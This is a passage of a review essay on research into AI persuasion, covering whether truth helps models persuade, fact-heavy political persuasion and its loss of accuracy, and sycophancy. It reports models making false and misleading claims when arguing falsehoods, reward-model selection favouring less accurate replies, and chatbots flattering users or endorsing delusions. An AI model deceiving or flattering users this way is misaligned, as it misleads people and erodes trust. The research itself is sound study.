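The second row suggests that, without feedback, being wrong four times in a row made an adviser little or no less persuasive. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, and both advisers were arguing for a falsehood at that point, so it does not show a preference for liars. The result was even clearer in the second experiment, which used questions that participants felt unsure about. The adviser that had always been right succeeded 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 89% of the time.

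Feedback made people more careful about whom they trusted, but that doesn't by itself make true claims more persuasive than false ones. A formerly honest adviser succeeded with a *false* answer 67% of the time, as the table shows. In the first experiment, where participants were unsure, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them of false answers 96% of the time. A good reputation helps an adviser that saves its one lie for an important moment as much as it helps one that is always honest. Feedback would favour truth only over many conversations, and only if an adviser with a bad record can't return under a new name.

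This protection is also slow and incomplete. Participants' trust in the AI advisers started high and fell as the advisers made mistakes. After four exposed errors, participants in the first experiment rated the adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7 but still accepted its answer 61% of the time.

In the paid quiz, listeners seem to have learned somewhat more. Agreement with Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while agreement with its true answers showed no clear decline. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to agree with Claude afterward. Their overall agreement was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. If these people were simply stubborn, the same pattern should have appeared with human persuaders, but it didn't. Quiz takers may have been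 more alert because the quiz was twice as long as the sessions run by Jones and colleagues, or because it paid them for correct answers.

### True and invented evidence

*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) is the most optimistic of the four studies, though it addresses a different question. In its persuasion experiments, people wrote short messages to convince others of a claim. Some had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and others could write what they liked. GPT-3.5, another early OpenAI model, then wrote messages under the same three rules. Across these and two further experiments on attention-grabbing messages, with 4,607 participants in all, the truthful messages were more persuasive and people were more willing to share them. False messages often lowered belief in the claim, according to *New research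 suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026).

This study varied the truth of the evidence, while the other three varied the truth of the conclusion. A writer who must use false information also has a handicap that real deceivers don't, since a competent liar uses true facts wherever they help. Fay and colleagues found that persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed. Their results are good evidence that implausible falsehoods persuade badly, but much weaker evidence about falsehoods that a fluent model has made plausible.

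Letting a language model invent evidence may make it more persuasive by less than expected. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, used language models to write positive and negative articles from selected true facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The fabrications changed opinions substantially, but no more than the selected facts did. On many public issues, there are enough true statements to build a slanted case for either side.

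Questions about physics or probability differ from political ones because there may be no true facts that point to the wrong answer. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for a false answer, compared with 7% when they argued for a true one. They almost never relied on misleading statements alone. Preventing persuaders from making false statements would therefore probably weaken them more on a physics question than on a political one.

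Human persuaders also create an advantage for truth when they choose what to say. Fay and colleagues found that writers who were free to choose produced messages almost as truthful as those of writers who had to be truthful. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's results suggest that part of the reason may be a mistaken belief that the truth is more convincing. They offered senders double pay for a lie, and 81% lied when they got the money whether or not anyone believed them, but only 33% lied when they had to be believed to get it. A model instructed to defend an assigned answer doesn't choose whether to argue for the truth.

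### Truth and the model's own view

The true answer was usually also the one the model favoured, so the model may have been more persuasive because it was arguing for its own view rather than because the answer was true. Jones and colleagues could separate these explanations for human persuaders. In their fourth experiment, some of the persuaders were other participants, who had answered all the questions themselves and then argued for an assigned answer. On the final question, they did about as well when arguing for their own original answer as when arguing against it (50% versus 48%), whereas the truth of the answer mattered much more.

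| Human persuader's task | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for their own original answer | 56% | 43% |
| Argue against their own original answer | 74% | 26% |

People were most convincing when they argued for a true answer that they had originally got wrong, perhaps because they understood the listener's mistake after making it themselves. They were least convincing when they argued for a false answer after getting the question right, possibly because deliberate deception is difficult. Each cell averages only about 30 conversations, and the 13-point gap in the first row could be chance. Still, the results don't suggest that sincerely believing a false answer makes people as convincing as arguing for a true one.

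*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how well people can supervise AI systems, also provides some evidence about models. Participants discussed questions with a model that had made its own guess, and they moved toward the guess less when it was wrong. The model's preference for its own view can't explain the difference, because the guess was its own in both cases. Other explanations are possible. For example, the model may have argued less firmly where it was less sure. The participants' ability to detect errors was modest, as the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

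A better test would have a model argue for the correct answers to questions it gets wrong when asked directly. If those arguments were still more persuasive than its arguments for false answers, the advantage would come from the truth of the answers rather than from the model's belief in them. Such questions are getting harder to find, because researchers need to be sure of an answer that the best models don't know.

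### Whether better persuaders lose the advantage

In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded with 65% of true answers and 33% of false ones, a truth advantage of 32 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded with 78% and 63%, an advantage of 15 points that was only borderline significant. The difference between the two advantages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't show that the truth advantage shrinks with a stronger persuader.

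The paid quiz supports the same conclusion. Compared with human persuaders, Claude won 3.5 percentage points more agreement for true answers and 10.3 more for false ones. This comparison doesn't depend on what quiz takers knew beforehand, because that was the same for Claude and the human persuaders. But Claude had limited room to improve on humans for the true answers, where they had already won 85% agreement, and that affects the comparison.

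A persuader who always succeeded would have no advantage when arguing for true claims, because it would convince everyone of whatever it argued ($p_T = p_F = 1$). The change in accuracy would then be $A = 1 - 2b$, which is −40 points on a quiz where 70% of people start with the right answer. More powerful persuasion in both directions would lower accuracy most on questions that most people currently get right, and raise it most on those that most people get wrong.

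How quickly the advantage shrinks before that point depends on its source. Part of it came from models conceding, and this part is already disappearing. On the questions used in the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the earlier conversations where it had to defend a false answer, while GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. When Jones and colleagues removed concessions from the pooled data, the average truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the link between the advantage and listeners' confidence grew slightly stronger. The part that comes from listeners' knowledge may therefore last longer.

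The advantage of true claims may not last. GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of the conversations where it argued for a falsehood, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, and such statements were associated with successful persuasion even after the researchers controlled for other tactics. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for part of Claude's persuasive advantage over humans, and a model can add those words to any argument. GPT-5 was the newest model used as a persuader in these four studies, and much stronger models have come out since.

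*Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* reports Ari Deller's argument that models trained to persuade will produce so many convincing arguments for bad conclusions that being convincing will stop being a sign of a good argument. This was already nearly true for the unsure listeners in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The model convinced them of right and wrong answers about equally often, so finding its argument convincing gave them almost no evidence about whether the answer was right.

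## Why fact-filled arguments persuade even when the facts are wrong

A language model can change the mind of someone who cannot judge its argument, so something other than the listener's expertise must explain why the argument persuades. Experiments on conspiracy theories and on politics suggest that people respond mainly to specific, relevant statements of fact, or to statements that look like them.

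### Removing possible causes one at a time

Debunking might work because the evidence convinces people, because they defer to a machine that seems neutral, or because a patient conversation makes them feel understood. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to separate these explanations. In the first, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their average starting belief was about 82 out of 100. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time and checked whether the conversation still reduced belief.

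| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None (standard debunking) | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the model still described the theory as false, but used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. For example, its messages to people who doubted the official account of September 11 included appeals to think about the victims and first responders. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

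The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect.

These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences. In the first experiment, the researchers had a good chance of noticing a change only if it removed more than half of the effect, so friendliness or apparent neutrality could still contribute a few points. The ban also removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The model was always debunking, so the results show that evidence matters, but not that it has to be true.

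### Information density

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, studied politics on a much larger scale. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for stances on 707 political issues. The researchers measured opinions on the usual 0–100 scale and compared them with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version with web search scored each claim's accuracy. On a sample of messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

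Most policy stances are not true or false in the way that a claim about the Moon landings is, so the study measures the accuracy of a model's supporting claims rather than the truth advantage defined earlier.

Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions, most based on a theory of persuasion. The most effective set told the model to present many high-quality facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. That simple instruction was more effective than the well-known techniques of moral reframing, which ties a stance to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

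The instructions that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight sets of instructions, its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. An analysis of every condition in the study attributed 44% of the variation in persuasiveness to information density.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3 points. The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models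 gained only 0.6 points on average. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving a model information about the listener, such as their age, politics and initial opinion, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Relevance may still matter, because in a conversation a model can answer the objection someone has just typed without a profile of them.

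*Just the Facts* gives some reason to doubt that more claims are always better. The instruction to be brief cut the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, the estimated effect rose by 2.7 points, and the 95% interval just excludes a loss of 2.5. The two studies counted claims differently, so the comparison is rough, but there may be diminishing returns. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence could matter more than the amount.

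The link between facts and persuasion may also hold only for opinions, not actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants' sense of having learned something predicted how much their attitudes changed but not whether they acted. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

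### The loss of accuracy

In the 2025 study, 81% of fact-checked claims were rated accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
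| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Nobody had asked the reward model to favour falsehoods. It predicted only how far listeners would move, and it selected replies that were slightly less accurate. (Reinforcement learning on such a score would change the chatbot itself, and could teach it to fabricate.)

The instruction to use facts caused a larger drop in accuracy. It raised the number of claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, and lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Taking 10 and 25 as round figures, the model went from about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones to about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate, so roughly half of the additional claims were wrong.

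*How do AI models persuade?* offers an explanation that fits that pattern. It was published by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body whose researchers helped run the study. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of accurate ones and continue with weaker material. The institute stresses that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, also told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

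The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasiveness fell by 0.7 points, a change that was not statistically significant. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about how fabrication affects persuasion.

If models lose accuracy because they run out of facts, better-informed models should lose less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the same fact-heavy instructions to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model discussed 60 of the same issues with 1,500 British adults. It made about 2 checkable claims per message, up from an average of 0.7 in the earlier study, and the same fact-checking procedure rated 95.7% of them as accurate. It moved opinion by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label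 or warning.

A model can therefore present many facts and still be accurate, at least on political issues. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one model with one set of instructions, so they can't say whether it would have been even more accurate if asked for fewer facts. This kind of fact-checking also doesn't detect paltering, which means using individually accurate claims to make a misleading case.

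### Chatbots that argued for candidates

Researchers have used elections to test how well a model persuades when it is told to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises one such study, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's political preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

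The conversations moved support toward the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does. About a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed the candidate moved most, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. On the ballot measure, where people's views were perhaps less settled, the effect exceeded 10 points. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

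Lin and colleagues coded 27 persuasive strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. In Canada and Poland, they also ran versions in which the model could not use facts. Costello and colleagues report that this made the model much less persuasive.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but across countries and models, those supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information about one side than the other. The gap could also come from the arguments about these candidates in the models' training text, or from political bias in the fact-checking. The chatbots received the same instruction to be truthful for both sides, but their claims were still not equally accurate, and voters had no simple way to notice.

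### How much a false claim adds

It is possible to estimate whether listeners discount false claims by treating a conversation as a collection of claims, some of them false. Let $N$ be the total number of claims and $F$ the number that are false, and suppose that

$$\text{belief shift} = a + bN + cF$$

A true claim then adds $b$ points and a false one adds $b + c$. If listeners ignored false claims, $c$ would equal $-b$. If they couldn't tell true claims from false ones, $c$ would be zero, and if false claims were more persuasive than true ones, $c$ would be positive.

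Hackenburg and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to the conditions in their 2025 study and found no significant positive value of $c$. This supports the AI Security Institute's caution, but it is not reassuring, because false claims work as well as true ones when $c$ is near zero.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring $c$. It compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on British policy issues. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. If listeners had ignored the inaccurate claims, counting only the accurate ones should have predicted persuasiveness better.

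The comparison is indirect, since the researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims, and errors in the fact-checking would make the count of accurate claims look less useful than it is. But the listeners' reports are consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

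False claims can persuade partly because the conversations move quickly and leave people little time to check them. The models wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, and the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute to read, consider and verify each claim. People can see that an argument is specific, relevant and full of figures, but they can't look up the figures without leaving the conversation.

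When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation, and lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Listeners also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Because the limit changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, we can't tell whether the number of claims alone caused these effects. We also can't tell whether slower conversations would help people reject false claims in particular.

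Listeners who can't check a chatbot's claims can still become wary of the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labeling the chatbot as AI had almost no effect, since nearly everyone already knew it was AI. But when they also showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift in opinion fell by half, to 6.3 points.

This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where telling people about the AI's aim made no detectable difference. But the margin of error there included a loss of about half the effect, and the two warnings were different. Learning that a political campaign has told its chatbot to conceal something is more alarming than learning that an AI will try to change your mind about a conspiracy theory.

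Such a warning would not necessarily favour the truth. Nearly all the claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were accurate, so the warning made people resist a mostly accurate case. It could still help if it were shown mainly by dishonest campaigns, but they have the least reason to show it.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

On the optimistic reading, these experiments show that people are more reasonable than many psychologists had assumed. Believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds when they received relevant evidence, but sympathy and stories hardly moved them. Costello and colleagues conclude that such beliefs may persist because people rarely encounter good counterevidence. If reasons are what persuade people, the side with better reasons should win once a model can present them to everyone.

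The same finding also supports a pessimistic reading, because if reasons persuade people, a persuader that lacks good ones can invent some. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro raised belief even though most of its claims were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it further with a much smaller share of false claims, which fits Rand's view that lies have no special power to persuade. Lies can still persuade, though, if listeners accept them as readily as the truth.

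The two readings differ on whether listeners can tell good evidence from bad, and the pessimistic one has more support on that point. False claims fail when they sound implausible, as Fay and colleagues found, and confident listeners who know the subject catch some of the plausible ones. But language models are good at making claims sound plausible, and most people know little about most subjects.

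Better reasons could still win if something other than the listener kept the persuader from making false claims. How much difference this would make depends on the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions in their 2025 study moved opinion by 15.9 points, using 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. At 0.3 points per claim, removing the 7 or so inaccurate claims would reduce the effect by only about 2 points. The reduction should be larger on a question of fact, where the wrong side has few true statements to use instead.

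## How agreeable chatbots strengthen users' false beliefs without being asked

In the experiments described so far, someone had told the persuader which side to argue. A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief without being asked to persuade, by agreeing when a user states it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Because the user chooses the claim, a sycophantic model may tell one user that vaccines are safe and another that they are dangerous.

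### How training on approval can reward agreement

The usual explanation is that people like to hear that they are right. Preference training rewards a chatbot for answers that human raters prefer, so if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They use a standard idealisation of the training, in which the probability of each answer $y$ is multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that a user has stated a false belief and that every possible answer either agrees or corrects it. Let $p$ be the probability of agreeing before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting answers.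 Training then changes the probability of agreeing by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy rises whenever the multiplier for agreeing answers, $m_1$, is larger than the multiplier for correcting ones, $m_0$. How much it rises depends on how sure the model already was. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time. Users can therefore sway a model most easily where it is unsure. Some apparent flattery may be ordinary uncertainty, as the title of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests.

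Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

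Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Users who click a chatbot's thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

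However, most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. On all three tests, the models' sycophancy scores at the end of this imitation stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

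This doesn't rule out human approval as a cause, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. The small models may have learned from those answers to please raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. Their results still suggest that fixing the preference data alone would leave much of the problem in place.

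### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes this as biased sampling. The chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample.

Suppose a sleep supplement doesn't work, and 40% of its reviews are positive. If it worked, 60% would be. A user knows both percentages but not which one applies, and starts with a credence (degree of belief) of 50% that the supplement works. By Bayes' rule, each positive review multiplies the odds that it works by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each negative review divides them by 1.5.

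An impartial chatbot picks 50 reviews at random, typically 20 positive and 30 negative. The odds that the supplement works become $1.5^{20-30}$, or about 1 to 58, and the user's credence falls to 2%. A sycophantic chatbot picks reviews as if the user's guess were right. If the user guesses that the supplement works, the chatbot typically shows 30 positive reviews and 20 negative.

| User's first guess | Credence that it works, impartial chatbot | Credence that it works, sycophantic chatbot |
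|---|---|---|
| It works | 2% | 98% |
| It doesn't work | 2% | 2% |

The sycophantic chatbot makes both users almost certain, but only one is right. If half of all users make each guess, their average credence is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that the average credence doesn't change if users state guesses in proportion to their credences and the chatbot samples as if each guess were true. The chatbot has no truth advantage because it moves the users who were right toward the truth as far as it moves the others away from it.

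The users in this example reason perfectly. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose the reviews without regard to what they had said.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's number game. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people who play this kind of game guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences, and its instructions differed between groups of participants.

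| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group talked with a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

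It's less clear that sycophancy explains the ordinary chatbot's result. After 2-4-6, a sequence like 8-10-12 is an obvious next example, and GPT-5.1 might have offered it whatever the participant had guessed. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, so that sequence would confirm most guesses by accident. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes, including a habit of treating requests for help as requests for verification. The game involved no strong prior beliefs and took about five minutes, so the effect may be a different size in politics or health.

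### Simulated users who know about the flattery

In a long conversation, the user's opinion affects the chatbot's reply, which affects the opinion the user states next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop over 100 rounds. The user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question and updates by Bayes' rule. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the stated opinion, even if the chatbot has to invent it.

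The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% confident in the false answer. This almost never happened when the chatbot was impartial and users took every reply to be impartial. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused it less often than a sycophantic one.

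Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from inventing facts. This helped, but users still became certain of falsehoods more often as sycophancy increased. The model's own numbers show why. When a user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, whereas an impartial reply would support it only 40% of the time. With ten facts to choose from, the chance would be over 99%. A ban on invention therefore offers the least protection on subjects where there are many facts to pick from. (This is a form of paltering.)

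Warning users also helped, but only partly. The warned users in the simulation knew exactly how a sycophantic reply works and estimated from the conversation how often they were getting one. They became certain of falsehoods much less often than unwarned users, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, sycophancy became easier to detect and the rate of false certainty fell.

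Warning users and restricting the chatbot to true facts partly worked against each other. Among warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts did more harm than one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective facts leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy for a wary user to notice.

These simulated users reason better than any human, but the chatbot is their only source of information, whereas a real person can ask a friend or read a newspaper. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers arbitrarily, so it can't predict how many people will be misled, but it does show that careful reasoning alone is not enough to protect them.

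### Students with mistaken ideas

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured the practical harm of sycophancy by asking 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only the sycophantic one had instructions to validate the student's ideas.

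Students improved the program by 49% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and by 5% with the sycophantic one, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means a full repair. They asked questions based on misconceptions at about the same rate with both chatbots, but spent far more time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic one. One student asked about a problem that didn't exist, got code to fix it, and spent several more messages trying to make that code run.

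Before and after each task, the students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. The less sycophantic chatbot reduced their confidence in false beliefs, while the sycophantic one produced no significant change. In this experiment, the sycophantic chatbot therefore harmed mistaken students by failing to correct them, rather than by making them more confident in their false beliefs.

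The gap in performance probably overstates how much reducing sycophancy would help in an ordinary chatbot. A separate model, which could see the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot therefore had information about the student's errors that an ordinary chatbot often lacks.

Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to agreeableness, and they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed their own questions for the poor results. One student rejected a correct warning from the less sycophantic chatbot and then rated it as unreliable. If students' ratings had been used as a training reward, as thumbs-up ratings were at OpenAI, that chatbot would have been penalized for its correct warning. Bo and colleagues had only 24 participants, all from one university, but their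 results help explain why OpenAI's user tests did not reveal the problem.

### Conversations that became delusional

The most serious reports concern people who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that their chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 such people's conversations with chatbots. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, where a delusion meant an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

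By human raters' judgment, about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were false alarms. The labelling also missed about a fifth of the real cases. If these error rates hold for the whole dataset, the true figures are about 26% for chatbots and 13% for users, so chatbots still endorsed delusions about twice as often. Chatbots usually write longer messages, which gives each message more chances to include an endorsement, so the gap doesn't show that they were twice as deluded or that they started the delusions.

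To study who influenced whom, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the data much better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when it included only users' influence on chatbots. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer.

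The chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence overall. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and multiplied the odds that the user would endorse one by about 1.5. This problem differs from sycophancy because once a chatbot has agreed with a false claim, the agreement is part of the text it continues, and it tends to stay consistent with that text even without further encouragement. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

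The sample can't show how common any of this is. The logs came from members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots harmed them, and from people whom media contacts referred to the researchers. Users who had similar conversations but came to no harm had little reason to join, so 28.6% is not an estimate of how often chatbots endorse delusions in general. At least ten of the 19 people mainly used GPT-4o, so the results may not hold for newer models.

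The analysis can't prove cause and effect either. Delusional chatbot messages helped predict later delusional user messages, as they would in a feedback loop, but a worsening illness or a sleepless week could also make both kinds of message more likely. An experiment would settle the matter, but it would be unethical because it would mean trying to make people delusional.

### Current models and the problem with contradiction

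Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Tests with a single question may miss some sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often a user's wrong opinion made three models abandon answers they demonstrably knew. All three did so more often when the user stated the opinion over several rounds than in one.

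Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method would also leave in place any sycophancy the model had before preference training. At that stage, the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied scored between 51% and 61% on a test of giving up correct answers under pressure.

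The penalty also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. Otherwise, a developer could only penalise agreement in general, and a model that contradicts everyone still bases its answers on what the user said rather than on what is true, just as a model that agrees with everyone does. It would convince the sceptical user in the supplement example that the supplement works. In the paid quiz described earlier, where about 70% of people's unaided answers were right, it would have argued against the correct answer about 70% of the time.

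Contradicting people's guesses with true examples does not always lead them to the right answer. In the number game, only 14.1% of participants who saw valid sequences chosen to conflict with their guesses found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences. With about 100 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

A rule against arguing for falsehoods on request wouldn't stop a sycophantic chatbot from strengthening false beliefs, because nobody asks it to persuade them and it may never say anything untrue. To catch the problem, a developer has to look at the effect on the user, for example by scoring how accurate the user's beliefs are at the end of the conversation.

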